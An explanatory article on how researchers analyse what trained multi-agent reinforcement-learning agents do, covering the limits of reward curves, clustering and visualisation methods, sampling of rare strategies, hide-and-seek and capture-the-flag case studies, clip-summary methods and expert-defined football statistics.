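# How researchers find out what trained multi-agent reinforcement-learning agents do: manual analysis and automated discovery

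## What behavioural analysis of trained agents is, and why reward is not enough

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. Researchers have used it to build strong players of StarCraft II, Dota 2 and capture the flag. The people who set up the training write the rules of the environment and a reward, which is a number that each agent receives at every step and the training algorithm tries to increase. The agents learn their strategies during training, and these can surprise the people who ran it. Behavioural analysis is the study of what trained agents do, using recordings of their play, numbers computed from those recordings, or the values inside their neural networks.

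In a simple example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow simulated corridor, and each can step forward, to its own left or to its own right. Each earns 1 point if they get past each other and 0 if they collide. Each robot has a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that picks its next action from what it observes. One meeting is an episode, and its record is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ holds both robots' actions. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, which here is 0 or 1. A training run is one complete training from one random starting point, the seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the policies saved during the run.

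Suppose both robots learn to keep left in one run and to keep right in another. Each run has a perfect return of 1, but a robot from one run collides every time with a robot from the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, works through the same case with two agents that score a point for matching symbols. Neither run failed, and the mean return of 1 doesn't show that the agents settled on incompatible conventions.

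### Equal returns, different behaviour

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, built an environment that makes the problem easy to see. Three agents start at the centre of a flat area with three hills, each equally far away. An episode lasts 50 steps, and at each step every agent pushes itself in some direction. Agents earn reward by climbing any of the hills. The researchers trained the trio 50 separate times, for 100,000 steps each, and saved a trajectory every 200 steps, giving 25,000 trajectories from all stages of training.

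Two of the 50 runs, labelled A and B, end with similar returns, but plots of the paths that the agents take at the end of each run show different behaviour. Agent 1 behaves the same way in both runs, while agents 0 and 2 go to different hills in A than in B. The return curve doesn't show this difference because three agents can choose among three hills in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and if all the hills give the same reward, all 27 have the same return. The example also shows why analysts of MARL distinguish joint behaviour (what the agents do together) from local behaviour (what one agent does). The joint behaviour differs between A and B, although agent 1's local behaviour is the same.

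Returns need not be exactly equal for this to happen. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers must each enter the left or the right door, and a victim is behind one of them. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both pick the correct door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. A team that follows its signals averages −0.4, while a team that ignores them and always enters the same door averages 0. Scores in single episodes range from −20 to 10, so an analyst would need roughly 7,000 episodes from each team for that gap to reach two standard errors. An analyst who checked whether the actions depend on the signals would see the difference almost at once.

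In a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the return can be even less informative. Garrido-Merchán gives a case in which play moves steadily away from equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing) over two thousand training steps. The measured divergence rises from 0.036 to 1.202 while the return stays at zero. He concludes that a learning curve of agents playing against their own training partners is uninformative about the quantity of interest, except where all agents share one payoff and a central controller picks their actions. He proposes better measures, such as the return when agents from separate runs play together. That return would show that the two corridor robots fail as a pair, but not that one keeps left and the other right.

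The same difficulty arises with single agents. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained single agents to forage in a large simulated world. The reward depended only on whether health, food, drink and energy stayed above half their maximum, not on how an agent found its food. When the researchers restricted an agent's view to what lay in front of it, major differences in behaviour did not show in the final performance. Reward can hide even more about several agents, because they can earn the same total by dividing the work in many ways.

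Return is still the quickest way to find out whether agents have learned the task at all. In the hill-climbing data, about 24% of trajectories earned less than half of the best observed return, and those with extremely low returns were mostly random movement from early in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues want behavioural analysis to complement reward monitoring.

### Four steps, and who carries them out

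An analyst who wants to go beyond the return has to represent the play, group it, name the groups and check them. For the hill-climbing recordings, she might represent each episode by where the agents finished, by their whole paths, or by the distances between them. Every choice loses some information. With final positions alone, an agent that visited two hills looks the same as one that walked straight to the second. She then groups similar episodes together. Watching all 25,000 would take about 69 hours at ten seconds each, which is one reason to use an algorithm for this step. The algorithm only lists the episode numbers in each group, so somebody has to look at examples and give the group a name such as "all three agents go to the top-left hill". Finally, the analyst checks whether the name fits episodes that nobody looked at while choosing it, and whether the same groups come back with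 different settings or fresh training runs.

"Manual" and "automated" describe who carries out each of these steps, and the answer is rarely the same for all four.

| Step | By hand | By algorithm | What a person still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent | Pick measurements, such as the share of long passes | Train a network to compress trajectories | The inputs, and how far to compress them |
| Group | Sort recordings by eye | Run a clustering algorithm | The number of groups, or how alike members must be |
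| Name | Watch examples and write a label | Have a language model describe examples | The instructions, and which examples it receives |
| Check | Replay episodes and look for exceptions | Compute scores, repeat with new seeds | Which result would count as failure |

Omidshafiei and colleagues complain that earlier insights into multi-agent systems often came from people detecting clusters of behaviour by hand, or from statistics that human experts had defined for particular behaviours. Their examples include inspecting trajectories in a simulated game of hide-and-seek and measuring pass ranges and frequencies in simulated humanoid football. The complaint is fair, but the two methods have different weaknesses. Detection by hand depends on who is watching and how many recordings they are willing to watch. An expert-defined statistic scales well, but it measures a behaviour that somebody already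 had in mind, so strategies that nobody imagined go unmeasured.

Their own method, the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), uses a neural network to do much of the representing and grouping. The researchers still chose the network's inputs and how many groups to look for, then read the plotted paths to identify the behaviour in each cluster.

A more recent study about testing reinforcement-learning agents has the same mixture. *Learning from the Test* (2026) groups an agent's trajectories from starting states that trigger faults. It measures the distance between two trajectories with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes the time axis of one to match the other, so trajectories of different lengths can be compared. The algorithm starts with each trajectory in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest pair. Researchers don't have to fix the number of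 groups beforehand, but they do have to choose a threshold at which merging stops, and a higher threshold gives fewer "behavioural patterns". For a simulated two-legged walker, there were hundreds of patterns even at the loosest of the three thresholds the study tried. The number of behaviours found therefore depends on both the agent and the threshold.

Researchers have also begun to automate the naming of behaviours. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers derive categories from their material and stop when new material adds no more. Across six collections of agent trajectories, their pipeline recovered 73 to 91% of the failure modes on human-written lists. It also found patterns missing from those lists, but the percentages measure only how much of the lists it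 recovered, so they don't show whether the extra patterns are discoveries or mistakes.

### Tools for grouping and compressing play

K-means is the simplest common way to group data. The analyst picks a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the data. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, in six episodes a robot might spend 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 steps near its partner. With K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first pass leaves the value 1 alone and groups the other five around a new centre at 7.6. On the next pass, 2 and 3 join 1, the centres move to 2 and 11, and the algorithm stops with the two groups a person would have drawn. With K = 3, it splits one of these groups even though there is no reason to. The sum of squared distances to the centres still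 falls, from 4 to 2.5, so a tighter fit does not by itself show that another behaviour exists. *Demonstration of k-means assumptions*, from the widely used software library scikit-learn, shows how K-means also goes wrong on elongated clusters and clusters of unequal spread. It adds that real data have no uniquely defined true number of clusters, so the analyst has to choose K based on the data and the purpose of the analysis.

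A Gaussian mixture model relaxes some of this. It treats the data as coming from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the points, and it gives every point a probability of membership in each cloud:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

Suppose one behaviour produces values clustered tightly around 2 (standard deviation 1) and an equally common one produces values spread loosely around 11 (standard deviation 4). K-means with those centres would assign an episode with the value 6 to the first behaviour, because 6 is closer to 2 than to 11. The mixture model gives it a probability above 99% of belonging to the loose cloud, because 6 is four standard deviations from the tight centre and only 1.25 from the other. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation,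 alternates between computing these probabilities from the current clouds and adjusting the clouds to fit them. According to scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, the standard version always uses as many clouds as the analyst allows. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clouds, can help choose the number. In theory it recovers the true number only with plenty of data that came from such a mixture, and there is no guarantee that data on agents' behaviour does.

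Both methods need each episode as a short list of numbers, and raw play is long. One agent's path in the hill-climbing task is already 50 positions of two coordinates each. A variational autoencoder learns a compression. It consists of an encoder, a network that turns the path into a short latent vector of perhaps two numbers, and a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the path from that vector. If most of what distinguishes one path from another is the hill at the end of it, two numbers can be enough, and paths to the same hill should receive similar vectors. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the training method. The encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud of possible vectors instead of a single one, and training minimises

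$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the cloud for trajectory $\tau$, $p(z)$ is a reference distribution (in the simplest case a standard Gaussian around zero), and $\beta$ is a weight, equal to 1 in the original method. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the cloud departs from the reference. In one dimension, a cloud with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing. Moving its mean to 3 costs 4.5, and also shrinking its standard deviation to 0.1 brings the cost to about 6.3. So the encoder can set an episode apart only where that improves the reconstruction enough to pay for it. Too heavy a penalty blurs distinct behaviours together. When Omidshafiei and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.01, their clusters overlapped more and became slightly harder to tell apart,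 although the prominent ones survived.

Latent vectors often have more than two dimensions (4 or 8 in that study), so plotting them on a page means reducing them to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first two directions, or components, become the axes of the plot. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a biology paper, notes that two components often capture over 95% of the variance. The remaining variance can still matter. If robots travel anywhere from 0 to 1,000 metres and also either signal to their partner (1) or do not (0), the leading component is almost entirely distance, and signallers and non-signallers overlap along it. Rescaling the measurements beforehand would help, but it is another choice the analyst has to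 make. Omidshafiei and colleagues sensibly used PCA only to draw the trajectories, and found neighbouring ones by their distances in the full latent space.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, draws more striking pictures and needs more caution. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours. Then it arranges the points on the plane so that the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as it can manage. Earlier theoretical work had established that well-separated round clusters in the data do appear as clusters in the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the inference does not run backwards. Take four episodes in two pairs, with a squared distance of 1 inside each pair and 9 between the pairs. Add 1,000 to every squared distance.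 The actual distances are now about 31.6 and 31.8, so the pairs have practically vanished, yet the added constant cancels out of the neighbour probabilities and t-SNE produces the same plots as before. On a real set of 2,638 cells, Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset with far weaker clusters whose plot is essentially indistinguishable from the original's.

They also proved that a t-SNE plot cannot show one point as far away from all the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. A researcher using t-SNE to study trained agents could therefore miss a strategy that appears in only one training run out of fifty, even though that strategy may be the one worth finding.

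## Recording play and watching it

An analyst can miss a rare strategy because no recording contains it. If the agents use a strategy in 1% of episodes and she records 100 independent episodes, the probability that none of them contains it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. She needs to record at least 299 episodes to bring that probability below 5%.

Recording more episodes from the same training runs won't reveal a strategy that arises only in other runs. If one run in ten produces the strategy, three runs will all lack it with probability $0.9^3$, about 73%, however many episodes the researcher records from each. Getting that probability below 5% takes 29 runs. The 50 runs of the hill-climbing task would all lack such a strategy only 0.5% of the time, but few experiments are so easy to repeat.

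A strategy can be rare both across training runs and within a run's episodes. Suppose one run in ten produces it, and the agents from such a run use it in 1% of their episodes. An analyst who records 1,000 episodes from each of three runs has a 73% chance of missing it. If she records 100 episodes from each of 30 runs instead, the total is still 3,000 but the chance falls to 14%. She should therefore spread her recordings across as many runs as she has available. She should also vary the starting conditions, because these calculations assume independent episodes, and a hundred games from the same starting positions may provide little more information than a handful.

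### Checkpoints, opponents and logs

Strategies also come and go within a training run, so recordings of the final policies are not enough. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams, each with its own base, play on a map for five minutes. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be there. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base if its owners touch it first, but an opponent who reaches it first can pick it up.

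Midway through the 450,000 training games, the agents often followed a teammate around, but by the end they had mostly stopped. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the work, connects the change to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. An analyst who had saved only the last checkpoint would not know that the agents had once often followed their teammates.

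The choice of opponents and teammates also matters, as it did for the two corridor robots. The capture-the-flag agents trained as a population of 30, and there are 82,215 ways to pick four different agents from it and split them into two teams of two. Watching one game of each would take more than nine months nonstop. For their evaluation matches, Jaderberg and colleagues drew players at random from a pool that included agents from various stages of training, scripted bots and people. Random line-ups are a sensible way to estimate skill, but an analyst studying behaviour also needs to store the line-up with each recording to tell a general habit from a response to one particular partner.

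For every step, the researcher needs to record the full state of the game and each agent's observation, action and reward. The full state alone can be misleading, because an agent may see only part of it. Each capture-the-flag agent, for example, received only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own position on the map. In an overhead replay, an agent that runs into an opponent behind a wall looks reckless, although the opponent never appeared in its image. If the researcher also saves the policies and random seeds, she can rerun an episode with something changed, and she can compute the networks' internal values later instead of storing them all.

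Replay tools put these records side by side. *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of games for training language models as agents, comes with one that shows each observation with the model's written reasoning, its action and the reward. A researcher can use it to check what a learning curve doesn't show, such as whether an agent recovers from mistakes or repeats actions that leave it stuck. With several agents, researchers have more records to compare. For *MARLens* (2024), a tool for studying agents that control traffic lights, experts asked for a visual summary of each agent as well as a replay module. One explained, "Sometimes agents become uncontrollable and I don't know what happened exactly."

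### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known discoveries made by watching agents play come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a world with simulated physics, randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and no agent earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider receives 1 point per step if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents earn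 nothing directly for touching a box or a ramp.

The researchers identified six strategies, which appeared in this order:

| Strategy | What the agents do | Episodes of training before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
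| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the fort | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy, and were surprised when two more followed. One of them, box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it is off the ground, so if it stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves too. Nobody had designed this move, so nobody had a reason to measure it beforehand. But anyone who watches a seeker glide across the floor on a box can see at once that something odd is happening.

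An even more surprising strategy appeared in a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had hoped. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box for the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. This joint behaviour would be hard to find in a record of any single agent.

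The reward curve would have been a poor guide to these changes. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill may not change a team's reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Researchers can use ratings such as Elo, which estimate strength from wins and losses, to tell that agents beat their earlier versions, but not whether the agents found a new strategy or got better at an old one.

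The researchers plotted three independent training runs, which is good evidence that the sequence of six strategies was not a fluke of one seed, but weak evidence that no other sequence exists. A strategy that arises in one run in ten would probably be missing from all three. More runs would have taken a lot of computing, because each needed 34 hours of large-scale training to get as far as ramp defence. An analyst could also miss a strategy by saving checkpoints too far apart. Seekers were able to use the ramps for only about 10 million episodes before hiders began to lock them away, so if checkpoints were 20 million episodes apart, there would be about an even chance that none fell in that interval.

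The list of stages also depends on the world in which the agents trained. When Baker and colleagues took away the walls, they found four stages instead of six. When they also cut each side to one agent, they found two, and the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields. The number six also partly reflects how people chose to divide what they saw. They counted ramp use and the response to it as two stages, but chasing and running away as one.

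A person who watched 1,000 episodes from the first 380 million would have seen one in every 380,000. Such a small sample was enough in this game because each strategy became common and looked quite different from the last. Baker and colleagues warned that as environments grow, "evaluating progress by qualitative observation will become intractable". They already supplemented their viewing by measuring how far the agents moved objects and counting how many they locked.

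### Finding a weakness by playing

People can learn more about agents by playing against them. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of their capture-the-flag agents. The first test used one complicated map that the agents had never seen in training. The testers played exploratory games, then studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes. They planned captures that avoided those routes and talked to each other to coordinate. After six hours of practice, they were winning consistently.

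In a second test, the map changed with every game, as it had during training. The testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Researchers later retrained the agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second, to bring their reactions closer to a person's. Jaderberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that the testers won 30% of games against those agents and strong human players won 21%.

This is stronger evidence than a description from someone who only watched, because the testers used what they had seen to predict which way the agents would come, and relied on that prediction in their games. If the agents hadn't kept to their routes, the plan would have failed. It is harder to say how much of the success came from knowing the routes. Communication alone was not enough, since the testers could also talk to each other on the changing maps, where they mostly lost. But six hours on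 one map had also taught them their own way around it, and the two tests can't separate the effect of that from the effect of knowing the agents' habits.

The testers could exploit this weakness only after long practice on one map, so an average win rate over random maps would not reveal it. An analyst who suspects a weakness of this kind should record many games on a few fixed maps as well as a few games on many maps.

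### Letting an algorithm choose the clips

Most of any long recording is dull, and a viewer's attention runs out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used an algorithm to pick out the moments worth seeing. It relies on an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward that will follow each action open to it. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the best action and the worst:

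$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

They tested it on a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Next to a ghost, an agent might expect to score another 900 points if it turns away and another 50 if it walks on, so the importance is the difference, 850. In an empty corridor, it might expect about 900 in either direction, so the importance is close to zero.

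The algorithm ran each agent for 50 games and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important of the five whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen moment, so that viewers could see how the agent got into the situation and what it did next. The most important moments are often nearly identical, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one in the collection and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. This way, a less important scene of a different kind can stay in the collection.

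In the first user study, 40 people saw clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores ranged from about 2,260 to 3,830 points. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Judging by the participants' comments, the strongest agent seemed to take more risks early on. In a second study with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

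The participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. When they compared the middle agent with the strongest, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS remains a common point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline for a newer kind of summary. But participants in the user studies judged which agent was better, while an analyst usually knows the scores already and wants to know how the agents play, which HIGHLIGHTS can fail to show. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the most important states, so their summaries can look similar even when their overall ability differs greatly. The Q-values also come from the agent under study, so if it has not learned that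 a situation is dangerous, the situation gets a low importance score and the viewer may never see it.

The formula has further problems with agents in multi-agent games. The hide-and-seek agents had a network that estimated the value of a whole situation, not of each possible action, so the formula has no action values to compare. The capture-the-flag agents had 540 possible actions at every step, and at least one of them is nearly always terrible. Amir and Amir warn that when there are many actions, the gap to the worst one may mean little, because the agent would never consider it.

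Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, widened the search to several kinds of interesting moment. Their system looks for situations that the agent meets often or rarely, and for those where it is either nearly certain or unsure which action to take. It also finds points where the expected future reward is higher or lower than in the situations around them, and can show one continuous sequence from a low point to a high one. They tested the system on three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. The first agent had well-chosen settings. The second could see cars from further away and crossed more cautiously. The third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never learned to jump onto the logs, and it usually died when it stepped back from the grass between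 the road and the river and a car hit it.

The researchers recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. They described the agents only as "players", hoping that viewers would take them for humans. No type of clip gave viewers the right idea of every agent. After watching clips of frequent situations, people judged the relative levels of the three players almost perfectly, with a divergence from the truth of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they badly misjudged which players needed help (0.73). With clips of rare situations, the divergence was 0.92 for level and 0.03 for help. The best kind of clip therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know.

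Viewers who saw one clip of each type were the least confident, and their judgements were often poor. Half of those clips showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty, which made the players look worse than they were. Viewers who saw the single long sequence were the most confident and judged the players' relative ability fairly accurately. But none of the 11 kinds of summary made clear what was wrong with the frog that avoided the river. Viewers tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

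The original measures also counted how often an agent visited each state. That works in a simple game, but in hide-and-seek the agents' positions vary continuously, so the same state almost never recurs. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to agents with deep neural networks.

### Summaries of a whole team

All of these methods started with a single agent, and combining separate summaries of each agent can misrepresent a team. Suppose two rescue robots can each start with a fire or a victim. In 45% of episodes, robot 1 takes the fire and robot 2 the victim. In another 45% they swap, and in the remaining 10% both go to the fire. Each robot therefore goes to the fire first in 55% of episodes, so a summary of each robot's most common choice would show both at the fire, which happens in only 10% of episodes.

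Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the team's episode as one diagram instead. They start with an ordered list of each agent's completed tasks. Each task becomes a point labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow connects each task to the next one on an agent's list. The algorithm then deletes any arrow that repeats what a longer path already shows. If robot 1 clears rubble and then lifts a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the beam, arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the beam. No arrow connects the rubble and the fire, because the two lists don't show which came first.

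Viewers received the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, turned into tables and rules, and how often each plan occurred. In a study with 20 people, the average score was 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with this material, compared with 3.1 with a separate graph for each agent. The diagrams were also smaller, with 8 points for nine agents and seven tasks, compared with a total of 534 in the separate graphs.

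However, in that same setting, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so the "most frequent" plan occurred only once. The method also requires researchers to define the tasks in advance, and it detects completed tasks from rewards and changes of state. Nobody would have defined box surfing as a task beforehand. The diagrams are useful for seeing how a team divides up familiar work, but much less useful for finding strategies that nobody has thought of.

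### How often, and with what purpose

Clips chosen for their importance can't show how common a behaviour is. A video of a seeker surfing on a box, for example, shows only that it happened once. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and want future summaries to convey how likely each situation is. Sequeira and Gervasio warn that people extrapolate beyond the clips they see, and that participants in their study may have started with beliefs about how a normal person plays Frogger.

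An analyst can guard against this by using two sets of recordings. She finds candidate behaviours in the selected clips, then counts how many episodes in a random sample of other episodes contain each one. If a behaviour appears in 12 of 200 episodes, she estimates its frequency at 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%. She should write down what counts as an example before she looks at the random sample. Otherwise she can easily stretch the description to fit what she sees, and overlook episodes in which the behaviour should have occurred but didn't.

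Analysts also need to name behaviours carefully, because names often imply a purpose. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions. Viewers readily do the same with a simulated frog. The name "ramp defence" implies that hiders lock the ramps in order to stop the seekers. The habit plausibly spread because it stopped them, since hiders began to lock the ramps away soon after seekers had learned to use them. But a hider in the middle of a game may not anticipate what a seeker would do with the ramp. It may simply have learned to lock any ramp it can reach. A hider would act the same way in ordinary games in either case, so more watching won't show which is right. The analyst could more safely log that "hiders move both ramps to the edge and lock them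 before the seekers can move", and treat "defence" as a hypothesis to test.

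## Measuring behaviour with statistics defined by experts

Once an analyst has defined precisely what counts as a behaviour, a program can count how often it occurs. Suppose she has watched simulated footballers and suspects that they have learned to pass. She could define a pass as one player touching the ball and a teammate touching it next. That would include two teammates scrambling over a loose ball, so she sets a minimum distance of 5 metres. The count would still rise if the players got more touches, so she divides it by the number of touches. If the result is 6%, she needs a comparison, such as the same players earlier in training, to judge whether that is high.

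*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used this definition of pass frequency to study teams of two simulated humanoids, each with 56 joint movements to control. The players trained for six weeks, or 80 billion timesteps. They received rewards for goals and smaller rewards for running towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, but no reward for passing.

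| Statistic | What the program counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Ball control | Timesteps in which the player nearest the ball is on the team | All timesteps |
| Pass frequency | Passes of 5 m or more | All touches of the ball |
| Pass range | Passes of 10 m or more | All passes |
| Division of labour | Timesteps with both teammates within 2 m of the ball (subtract the result from 1) | Timesteps with at least one teammate within 2 m |

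In roughly the first day of training, the players learned to run, get up after a fall and win the ball. Division of labour fell at first because both teammates chased the ball at once, but it later rose to more than 0.85. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes of 5 metres or more, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres, up from less than 20% after one day.

Pass range is the share of passes that are long, so it could have doubled just because the players made fewer short passes. A team with 10 long passes and 40 short ones has a pass range of 20%, which rises to 40% if it makes only 15 short passes. Liu and colleagues also counted long passes per 90-second game, and that number kept rising for at least two weeks, so the players were making more long passes.

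### How a threshold can change the verdict

The full formula for division of labour is

$$\mathrm{DOL} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{both}}/T]}{\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{any}}/T]}$$

where $T$ is the number of timesteps in an episode, $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number in which both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball, $n_{\text{any}}$ is the number in which at least one of them is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes. Here are invented counts for two teams over 1,000 timesteps, first with the 2-metre threshold and then with one of 4 metres:

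| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one player within 2 m | 600 | 500 |
| Both within 2 m | 90 | 150 |
| **Division of labour at 2 m** | **0.85** | **0.70** |
| At least one player within 4 m | 800 | 750 |
| Both within 4 m | 480 | 225 |
| **Division of labour at 4 m** | **0.40** | **0.70** |

Team A looks better than team B with a threshold of 2 metres and much worse with one of 4, because its second player usually hovers about 3 metres from the ball, while team B's is either in the scramble or well away from it. An analyst has to use her knowledge of football to decide whether hovering counts as a separate job, since the formula doesn't determine this. The humanoids are 1.5 metres tall, so 2 metres is a reasonable definition of crowding, but she should try several thresholds before ranking two teams.

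The score depends just as much on the denominator. In their main text, Liu and colleagues describe division of labour as the share of all timesteps in which exactly one teammate is near the ball. On that definition, team A scores 0.51 at 2 metres instead of 0.85, because the denominator now includes timesteps when nobody is near the ball.

The reward may also have helped the players to spread out. Only the teammate nearest the ball earned anything for running towards it, so the other had no direct incentive to chase it. Even so, both crowded the ball early on under the same reward.

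### Borrowing a measure from human football

A more elaborate statistic, off-ball scoring opportunity, comes from the analysis of human matches. For each point on the pitch, it multiplies the probabilities that the ball goes there, that the receiving player controls it, and that a goal follows. Liu and colleagues took the value at the receiver's position for each pass above a minimum length (15 metres in the main text, 5 in the appendix). The average rose significantly during training, which they interpret as players learning to position themselves well.

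That interpretation needs some caution, because the researchers refitted the three models at each checkpoint. The scoring model uses the players' own record of goals from each distance. If the players learn to shoot twice as accurately, the model's 0.3 becomes 0.6 and the score doubles, even if the receiver stands in the same place. To isolate positioning, an analyst could apply one fixed scoring model to every checkpoint.

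A staged situation can give a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues set up five-second games in which one attacker starts deep in its own half, near the ball, and its teammate starts on a randomly chosen wing. A player that ignored its teammate would average 50% on a score for kicking towards the correct side. The trained players fell below 50% early on and eventually reached 60%. So they took account of the teammate, but the effect was much smaller than one might expect from a division of labour of 0.85.

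For the ordinary games, the three strongest players in a population of 16 each played 100 episodes against a fixed set of opponents. Fixing the opponents matters because a team's ball control depends on who else is on the pitch. A person would need 7.5 hours to watch the games for one checkpoint and 120 hours for all 16 checkpoints, while a program can apply the same definitions to every game. The published error bars cover only variation between those 300 episodes, so they don't show how much the values would change if somebody trained a new population.

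### Boxes, ramps and a strategy nobody expected

Baker and colleagues used simpler statistics to track the six stages of hide-and-seek. They measured the largest movement of any box or ramp and counted how many of each the agents had locked. They did this separately for the preparation phase, when only the hiders can move, so any movement in that phase could be attributed to the hiders.

The statistics tracked the stages fairly well. When hiders began to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. Ramp movement in the main phase rose when seekers started to use ramps. Box surfing caused a slight increase in box movement in the main phase, and hiders locked more boxes during preparation once they had learned to respond to it.

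Baker and colleagues object to these statistics because absolute movement does not show direction. A ramp gets the same value whether a seeker drags it 8 metres towards the fort or a hider drags it 8 metres away. They also expect good enough metrics to become difficult and costly to design as environments grow.

The numbers don't show why something moved, either. The researchers also trained agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward depended only on the positions of the boxes, these agents moved boxes a great deal, but they were being rewarded for almost exactly that. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider, which Baker and colleagues take as evidence that they divide the work. That may be so, but two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one.

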